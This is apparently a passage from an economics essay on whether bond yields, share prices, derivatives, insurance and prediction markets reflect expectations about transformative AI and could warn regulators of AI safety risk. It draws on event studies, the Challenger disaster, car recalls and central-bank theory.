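Government bonds have no direct connection to any AI company, so if their prices respond to AI news, investors probably expect AI to affect the whole economy. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it to maturity, and it falls when the price rises. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years falls by 0.1 percentage points, the bond's price rises by about 2%.

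People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer or think it might kill everyone, so either belief should raise bond yields. In the simplest models, each extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about 1 percentage point to yields. But if AI only makes the future more uncertain, people save more as a precaution and yields should fall.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

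To see how often chance would produce such a fall, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. The result is significant at the 5% level with a window of 15 trading days on either side, even after correction for testing many kinds of bond, but not with a window of 30 days on either side.

They then divided the releases using forecasts of when a general AI system will arrive, taken from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, because there is no reason for unrelated economic news to follow the forecasts. Björkegren's study of open and closed models, which built on an earlier version of this work, found a similar fall around closed releases.

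The evidence that bond yields respond to AI is fairly good, but it is much less clear what the response reveals about investors' beliefs. Expecting either a boom or extinction should raise yields, but yields fell when laboratories released strong AI models. In a simple economic model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Taken literally, this means investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited wealth, with each release. Andrews and Farboodi find the figures surprisingly large and some of the economic model's assumptions implausible.

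They also tested whether a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could be the whole explanation. Human extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for longer-maturity bonds, so something else must have contributed.

There are several other explanations:

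- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.
- Wealthy households may save much of their gains from AI, which raises demand for bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Insurance against a US government default did not become clearly cheaper around the releases, which counts somewhat against this.
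- Investors may fear a disaster that leaves them alive but poorer. Safe bonds would then be more valuable, so this kind of catastrophe lowers yields while extinction raises them.

Nobody can read the risk of an AI catastrophe directly from bond yields, because expecting a survivable disaster and expecting extinction would push yields in opposite directions, and expecting a boom would push them in the same direction as expecting extinction.

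The study also covers few releases, and the windows around them overlap. A window of 30 trading days on either side of a release covers 61 days, so 30 windows add up to 1,830 days in a period of about 800 trading days. The average day therefore falls within more than two windows, and the study mostly compares days near many releases with days near few. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that allows for the overlap. The result keeps its direction when they drop any three releases, but it loses some of its statistical significance.

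The 13 model releases that disappointed forecasters may be more informative about the risk of a ban, because a ban on leading models would also mean slower progress. Government yields barely changed around these releases, but the extra yield that companies pay to borrow rose significantly. Lenders may have thought that companies' finances depended on rapid progress in AI. The comparison is rough, since a weak release is a much smaller shock than a ban and does not carry the same news about safety.

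### Where the studies agree and clash

The three share-price studies all report a positive premium, but they cover very different companies.

| Study | Shares that earned more | Adjusted extra return a month | Are AI developers in the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanhui Shen | Those that rise on political news about AI | 0.49% to 0.57% | Yes, among about 3,750 companies |
| Ceccarelli and Wang | AI users with low ESG scores | About 1.7% to 1.8% | Mostly excluded |
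| Kris Shen | Large companies that discuss AI often | 0.67% to 0.99% | Yes |

The studies agree most closely on the market's response to ChatGPT's release. In Ceccarelli and Wang's sample, companies with high AI exposure did about 1.9 percentage points better than others after the release. Kris Shen found a gain of about 1.5 points with a different measure and a sample that included technology companies. Investors seem to have welcomed the technology overall, even if they marked down badly managed companies that used it.

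The two studies conflict on regulation. Yanhui Shen treats news of Biden's executive order as part of a trend towards clearer rules, and finds higher returns on shares that gain from such news. Kris Shen treats the same order as bad news, and finds higher returns on large companies of the kind that lost from the order. If the order was typical of AI policy news, Yanhui Shen's method should predict lower returns for those companies. Both results could hold if most policy news was unlike the order, but then a premium for "AI policy risk" would mean something different in each study.

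The size of the premiums is another reason for caution. The raw results in Yanhui Shen's study imply that the difference in returns between the top and bottom groups has a volatility of about 10% a year. With nearly nine years of data, that difference must average about 6.6% a year to be statistically significant, and the study reports roughly that much after adjustment. In the earlier peso-problem example, the risk of a ban added only about 2% a year to returns. Detecting an effect that small at the same volatility would take almost a century of data.

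## Whether prices could warn of safety risk

Researchers may one day be able to use average returns across many companies and years to estimate how much extra return investors demand for bearing the risk of a ban. But a regulator who wants a warning needs a sign that a particular company's product is about to cause serious harm, early enough to act on it.

Share prices could warn of safety risk because traders can profit by acting on evidence before it is public. In the earlier example, a company's shares are worth 100 without a ban and 60 with one, and they trade at 98 because investors put the chance of a ban at 5%. A trader who finds evidence that the chance is 50% knows that the shares are worth only 80. The trader can borrow shares, sell them at 98 and buy them back once the evidence is public, for an expected profit of 18 a share. This selling lowers the price, so a regulator could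 notice the fall before seeing the evidence.

Bank supervisors in the United States already use prices this way. According to Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009), Gary Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued that market data arrive almost continuously, come from many people with money at risk and cost supervisors almost nothing.

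The trader's expected profit shrinks quickly as the evidence becomes vaguer. If investors ignored that 5% chance, a short seller could expect to earn only about 2% a year. A share with a volatility of 1.5% a day moves by about 24% in a typical year, and the short seller must also pay a fee to borrow it. Few traders would take that bet, so prices are more likely to reflect a specific discovery than a general danger.

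### The Challenger disaster

The best-known evidence that market prices can be informative comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch at 11.39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four listed companies had built or serviced most of the shuttle. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) traced the four companies' share prices minute by minute.

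| Company | Role | Share of sales to NASA | Lowest price in the first half-hour | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | Trading halted | −11.9% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −5.1% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −8.5% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −6.1% | −2.5% |

The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol at 11.52, five minutes after the news reached traders, because there were far more sellers than buyers. Morton Thiokol's shares kept falling when trading resumed, while the other three recovered most of their losses. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the rubber seals in the company's boosters became less resilient in the cold, and in June a presidential commission blamed the seals.

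The blog post *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) objects that Morton Thiokol's shares may have fallen further only because the company depended more on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin had already answered this with the sales figures in the table. If lost NASA sales alone explained the falls, Morton Thiokol's shares should have dropped about 4.5%. Allowing for the Dow Jones index's 1.1% rise that day raises this to about 5.4%, still less than half of the actual fall.

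Morton Thiokol's loss of $200 million in market value was also about the right size. The company later paid or gave up about $207 million, mostly profits on a contract for new boosters that it decided not to bid for.

This is still one case, and it is famous because the traders were right. With four suspects, the company at fault would have the largest fall a quarter of the time by chance. The early prices were also misleading. Half an hour after the explosion, Martin Marietta had fallen the most, and Morton Thiokol, the company at fault, was down only 6% at its first trade after the halt.

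More importantly, the fall came after the accident, as investors quickly assigned blame, so it was not a warning. Morton Thiokol's shares did not drift down before the launch, although NASA had worried about the seals since 1982 and the company had asked outside engineers for help with them three months before the launch. The brokerage Kidder Peabody was optimistic about the shares the day before the launch, and the company's own engineers recommended a delay on the morning of the launch.

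An engineer would have had little financial reason to trade on this knowledge. Someone who put the chance of disaster on that launch at 10%, and expected the shares to fall 12% if it happened, would have expected to make 1.2% by selling short. They would have lost money nine times in ten if the shares rose at all after a safe launch. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that everyone who sold Morton Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided losses of only $113,575 in total. They found no reported insider sales that day and could not establish who had brought the information to the market.

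### Car complaints before recalls

Car recalls are a better test of whether prices could warn of safety risk, because drivers often report a defect long before the manufacturer acts. American drivers can send complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which makes them public. Researchers have matched these complaints with later recalls, share prices, mutual fund trades and carmakers' executives' sales of their own shares.

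Car models with more complaints in one quarter were more likely to face a recall in the next, and recalls that followed many complaints tended to cover far more cars. But carmakers' shares fell after the recall announcement, not as the complaints came in, and the abnormal losses were larger when there had been more complaints. A regulator would therefore have learned of the defect sooner from the complaints than from the share price.

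Mutual funds that focused on the car industry sold before recalls in line with the complaints, while mutual funds as a whole did not. The five highest-paid executives at the carmakers also sold their own shares heavily in the three months before a recall, especially when there were many complaints.

This is the nearest thing to evidence of a market warning, but it comes from who was trading, not from the price. The fund data identify individual funds only up to 2010, and executives sell shares for many reasons, such as paying taxes. The specialist funds may also have been too small a part of the market to move the price. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare trades by specialist AI funds, or by the companies' own executives, with a public record of incidents.

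### Missing harm and hidden information

One objection to using prices as a warning is that they leave out most of the harm a firm does to others. Prices reflect more of that harm where investors expect a ban or a damages award, so the objection is weakest where the authorities act reliably. If investors expect officials to ignore a danger, the price may barely fall, and a regulator who is reassured by this will ignore the danger, as investors expected.

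The second objection is that the people who know most about a product's safety work for its maker, and the law generally forbids them to trade on that knowledge. Prices did not reflect Boeing's simulator test, Cruise's full video or the weakness of Morton Thiokol's seals until after an accident. Information can still leak through whistleblowers, journalists and short sellers who investigate companies.

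Outside traders can test public chatbots for safety flaws themselves, which they can't do with aircraft. Anyone can spend a few thousand dollars trying to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. This helps with flaws in released models but not with unreleased models, such as those that found weaknesses in encryption before Anthropic and OpenAI told the public.

### When the regulator acts on the price

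Even if traders know everything, a regulator who acts on prices changes what can be inferred from them, because prices reflect what investors expect the regulator to do.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the problem in central banking. Suppose a central bank wants 2% inflation and adjusts interest rates until private forecasters predict 2%. The loop then runs as follows:

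1. Forecasters know that the bank will offset any shock they report, so they always predict 2%.
2. Because the forecasts never change, they no longer tell the bank that a shock has happened.
3. The bank doesn't know that it should act, so inflation moves away from 2%.
4. The forecasts of 2% were therefore wrong, and forecasters should not have made them.

No set of forecasts is consistent with the policy. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that the bank can learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

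Bond and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the price of one company's shares. Suppose a regulator can order a company to repair a faulty product. The repair adds 20 to the company's value by preventing lawsuits, but enforcing it takes effort, so the regulator wants to act only if the company would be worth less than 60 without the repair. A company worth 70 needs no order, and its shares trade at 70. A company worth 50 will get the order, so its shares also trade at 70.

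Suppose a healthy company is worth 70 without repairs and 90 with them, while a faulty one is worth 50 without repairs and 70 with them. A regulator who sees a price of 70 can't tell which company it is looking at. If it orders repairs at every company priced at 70, the healthy one becomes worth 90, so its price was too low. If it never does, the faulty one stays at 50, so its price was too high. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

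The regulator can avoid this problem if it has good information of its own. In this example, an estimate that is never wrong by more than 10 is enough, because the regulator then can't confuse a company worth 50 with one worth 70. If the error can be larger than 10, no consistent price exists, which Bond and colleagues interpret as dealers refusing to trade. When the largest error is just under 10, the regulator may act too often if it watches share prices, or too rarely if it watches debt prices. A regulator can therefore use prices to supplement its inspections, but it still needs the inspections.

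Some evidence of this pattern comes from banks. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly bad examination results, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in.

### Why a ban is different from a repair

A ban lowers the company's value, which removes the ambiguity in the simplest case. If the order subtracts 20 instead of adding it, the company worth 70 still trades at 70, but the one worth 50 trades at 30. Each price then matches only one company, and Bond and colleagues show that the regulator can read it correctly no matter how poor its own information is. Their example is a supervisor who sells off a failing bank's assets to repay depositors.

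That result assumes that the companies the regulator wants to stop have the weakest businesses. For AI the opposite may hold, because the same abilities can make a model both more profitable and more dangerous. Anthropic's encryption discovery, for example, was evidence of both commercial value and danger. Suppose one developer has an ordinary model and is worth 100. Another has a far more capable model and would be worth 150, but the model will lead to a ban that lowers the developer's value by 50. Both trade at 100, so the regulator again can't tell them apart from the price.

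The type of order also affects traders' incentives. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that a regulator who learns from prices can discourage people from trading on what they know. If a short seller who discovers a fault lowers the price, and the regulator responds by ordering a repair, the shares recover and the short seller earns less. A later version, *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014), distinguishes such corrective actions from ones that increase the original loss.

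A ban usually amplifies the effect of bad news on a company's value, so it should increase the reward for finding a real danger. It would also reward false alarms if a falling price were enough to trigger it, because a trader could sell a safe company's shares heavily, wait for the ban and buy them back cheaply. Bond and Goldstein's *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015) concludes that governments sometimes do best by committing to limit their reliance on prices.

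Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, calculate how much reliance is best in a simple model of a central bank. Traders have private information and also hear a common market story, and they want to guess what the bank will do. The weight they put on their private information is

ξ = β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ))

Here λ is the weight that the bank gives to the market signal, w is how much traders care about guessing the bank's action, β is the precision of their private information, and α is the precision of the common story. If w and α are 1 and β is 2, traders give their private information a weight of 0.67 when the bank ignores the market, 0.5 when λ is 0.5, and zero when the bank relies completely on the market. The best λ in this example is 0.63 if the bank can commit to it in advance. A bank that can't commit ends up at 0.71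 and gets a less informative signal.

In *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, the economics blogger Bill Woolsey (2011) argues that Bernanke and Woodford are too confident in central banks' own models. He says neither central bankers nor private forecasters know the true model, so the bank should combine both sets of forecasts. He also quotes a milder proposal from Bernanke and Woodford's paper, in which the bank would explain publicly why its forecast differs from private ones. An AI regulator could similarly publish its reasons whenever it left a product on sale after an unexplained fall in the maker's shares.

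### How often an alarm would be right

Even a genuine signal from share prices would usually be wrong, because bans are rare. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of a ban in any quarter, and an alarm based on its share price sounds before 30% of bans and in 5% of the quarters when no ban follows. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 company-quarters, such as 100 companies followed for 25 years.

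| | Ban follows | No ban follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 495 | 525 |
| No alarm | 70 | 9,405 | 9,475 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 30 of the 525 alarms are right, or about 5.7%. False alarms outnumber true ones because they come from a much larger group, the cases without a ban. Even if every ban were caught, only 100 of 595 alarms would be right, or 17%. With 30% of bans still caught, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.3% for half of the alarms to be right.

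An alarm that is right 5.7% of the time would be too unreliable to justify banning a product, but it might justify an inspection. The regulator would make about 18 inspections for each company heading for a ban, compared with 100 if it chose companies at random. American law already uses prices to help choose which companies to examine. Bond and colleagues note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to consider share-price volatility when it decides whose disclosures to review.

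A second signal would help if its errors were unrelated to those in prices. If complaint records had the same error rates as prices, both alarms would sound before 9 of the 100 bans and in about 25 of the other 9,900 quarters. About 27% of these double alarms would come before a ban, but the regulator would miss 91 bans if it acted only on these.

The error rates would be hard to measure. If 20 AI companies had listed shares and each had a 1% chance of a ban every quarter, there would be fewer than one ban a year on average, and ten bans would take more than 12 years. An inspection might also lead a company to fix a fault before any ban, and the correct alarm would then look false.

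### Which prices could carry the signal

Share prices are only one possible source of warning. The prices of other instruments reflect different things, and the instruments most closely tied to a ban or to harm tend to be the hardest to trade.

| Instrument | What its price measures | Trading in 2026 | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Expected profits, after every kind of risk | Very heavy at the largest AI companies | Sell short and spread an alarming story |
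| Options | The chance and size of a large fall by a set date | Heavy at large companies, but thinner for strikes far below the share price | Buy a few cheap puts to make a crash look likelier |
| Credit default swaps | The chance that a company fails to repay its debts | Rising fast for indebted technology companies | Buy protection in a contract that few dealers quote |
| Insurance | Claims that the insurer expects to pay | None, because the contracts are private | Hide incidents from the insurer |
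| Prediction markets | The chance of a named event by a set date | Often thin for particular rules | Make a modest bet, or trade on inside knowledge of the decision |

Anthropic's shares trade heavily enough that manipulating their price is expensive. Related products also trade outside the stock exchange. EconoTimes' *Credora Review Finds Seven of Eight Anthropic Products Expose Holders to Debt* (2026) reports that a contract tracking Anthropic's share price on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid had more than $3.1 billion of trading between 19 and 23 November. Eight digital tokens linked to the company had about $306 million, but seven of them gave holders a claim on the issuer's debt, so their prices partly reflect whether the issuer will pay. Cryptocurrency exchanges are open at weekends, when news such as the joint encryption statement can arrive, but fewer people trade then, so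 prices are easier to manipulate.

Option measures have produced weak and mixed results on AI risk, and they are least suited to the newest companies. If Anthropic's shares kept moving by 8% a day, a typical quarterly move would be about 63%, so a put that pays out after a 40% fall would be expensive with or without the risk of a ban. At a company with a daily volatility of 1.5%, a typical quarterly move is about 12%, and the same put would be almost worthless unless investors feared something unusual. But the less volatile companies are mostly large ones for which an AI ban would matter less.

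A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, in return for a regular fee. Demand for these contracts was high in October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring against defaults by US technology companies had reached record levels, particularly because of data centres that depend on future revenue. DiMauro's *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (2026) reports that investors were buying protection against defaults by heavily indebted companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* says the buyers wanted protection against a reversal of the AI boom.

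None of this was a safety warning, and a regulator who had used the swaps as an alarm would have inspected companies whose main problem was debt. The risk of a ban has only a small effect on the swap fee, which is roughly the yearly chance of default times the share of the debt that lenders would lose. If the chance of a ban is 1% per quarter, or about 4% a year, one ban in ten leads to default, and lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, the risk of a ban adds 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.24 percentage points a year, to the fee. Ordinary worries about borrowing can easily move the fee by more than that.

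Insurance premiums come closest to measuring external harm, because liability insurers pay the people a product injures. An insurer can also demand test results and incident records before it quotes a price, which no shareholder can do. But most policies cap the payout. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a 1% chance of a disaster adds $1 million to the expected claims whether the disaster would cost $100 million or $100 billion. Liability cover also doesn't usually pay for sales lost to a government order, so the premium would not reflect the risk of a ban.

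Exclusions are easier to observe than premiums because standard policy wording is often public. Since January 2026, optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, has let them write general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. But exclusions are ambiguous, because an insurer may think the product is dangerous or may only lack the data to set a price. A regulator also can't use an exclusion for all generative AI to decide which developer to inspect.

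### Prediction markets on bans

A prediction market on the regulator's decision would distinguish between the two companies priced at 70. If the contract on a repair order trades near $1, the regulator is looking at the company worth 50. If it trades near zero, the company is worth 70. Bond and colleagues prove that in their model a market of this kind lets the regulator act correctly however poor its own information is. They point to futures on the Federal Reserve's interest rate as a working example for monetary policy. A ban suits such a contract because everyone can see whether it happened.

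Their proof assumes that traders collectively know the company's true condition. That is often false for AI safety, and a prediction market can't reveal what none of its traders know.

Rare events are also hard to trade. Suppose a contract expires in a year and pays $1 if a ban comes by then. If the true chance is 1% and savings earn 4%, a buyer should pay slightly less than 1 cent. A seller who must deposit the rest of the dollar for the year needs almost 5 cents to match the return on savings. No price suits both, so a quoted price of 3 cents would do little to show whether the chance is 1% or 3%. Platforms can narrow the gap by paying interest on deposits.

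Thin trading makes manipulation cheap. If $50,000 were enough to hold a contract on a ban at 2 cents, a company worth $1 trillion could afford to make itself look safe. Other traders would have a reason to bet against the company, but only if they had better information and could wait for the contract to expire. Officials who already know the decision could also trade on it, which would make the price more accurate but give them a personal stake in the ban.

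### Disclosure that would make prices more useful

The cases suggest that the main obstacle to prices warning of safety risk is traders' limited access to information. Rules that make safety information public would help prices reflect that risk, and would help regulators, journalists and customers even if prices never responded.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it keeps the individual reports confidential and provides for anonymous summaries. Confidentiality may encourage frank reporting, but it also keeps traders from learning which company's shares to mark down. By contrast, the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks requires companies to report an attack publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material.

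Publication alone is not enough, since most investors missed the car complaints even though they were public. A more useful rule would require AI developers to report incidents in a standard format and on fixed dates, along with the number of people using the product, because ten serious failures in a thousand uses is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. Releasing the reports after trading closes would also give researchers a clear date for an event study.

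Regulators could publish more as well, starting with the conditions under which they would ban a model. Investors could then estimate how likely an incident is to lead to a ban instead of guessing at the politics. Bond and colleagues find that a regulator who publishes its own assessment can interpret prices more reliably, provided the assessment is already fairly accurate. They also warn that a company that expects publication may give inspectors less access.

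Executives' share sales deserve attention because they preceded car recalls. American law requires senior executives to report their trades, usually within two business days, so a regulator could compare those filings with the incidents a company has reported privately. Barring executives from selling while a serious incident is unresolved would be fairer to other shareholders, but it would remove one of the few early signals supported by evidence.

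Some safety information is too dangerous to publish in full. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced the encryption weaknesses, and a detailed account of how to make a model produce a weapon would do more harm than good. A company can still disclose an incident's date, severity and type, and whether it has fixed the cause, which is most of what an investor needs to estimate the chance of a ban.
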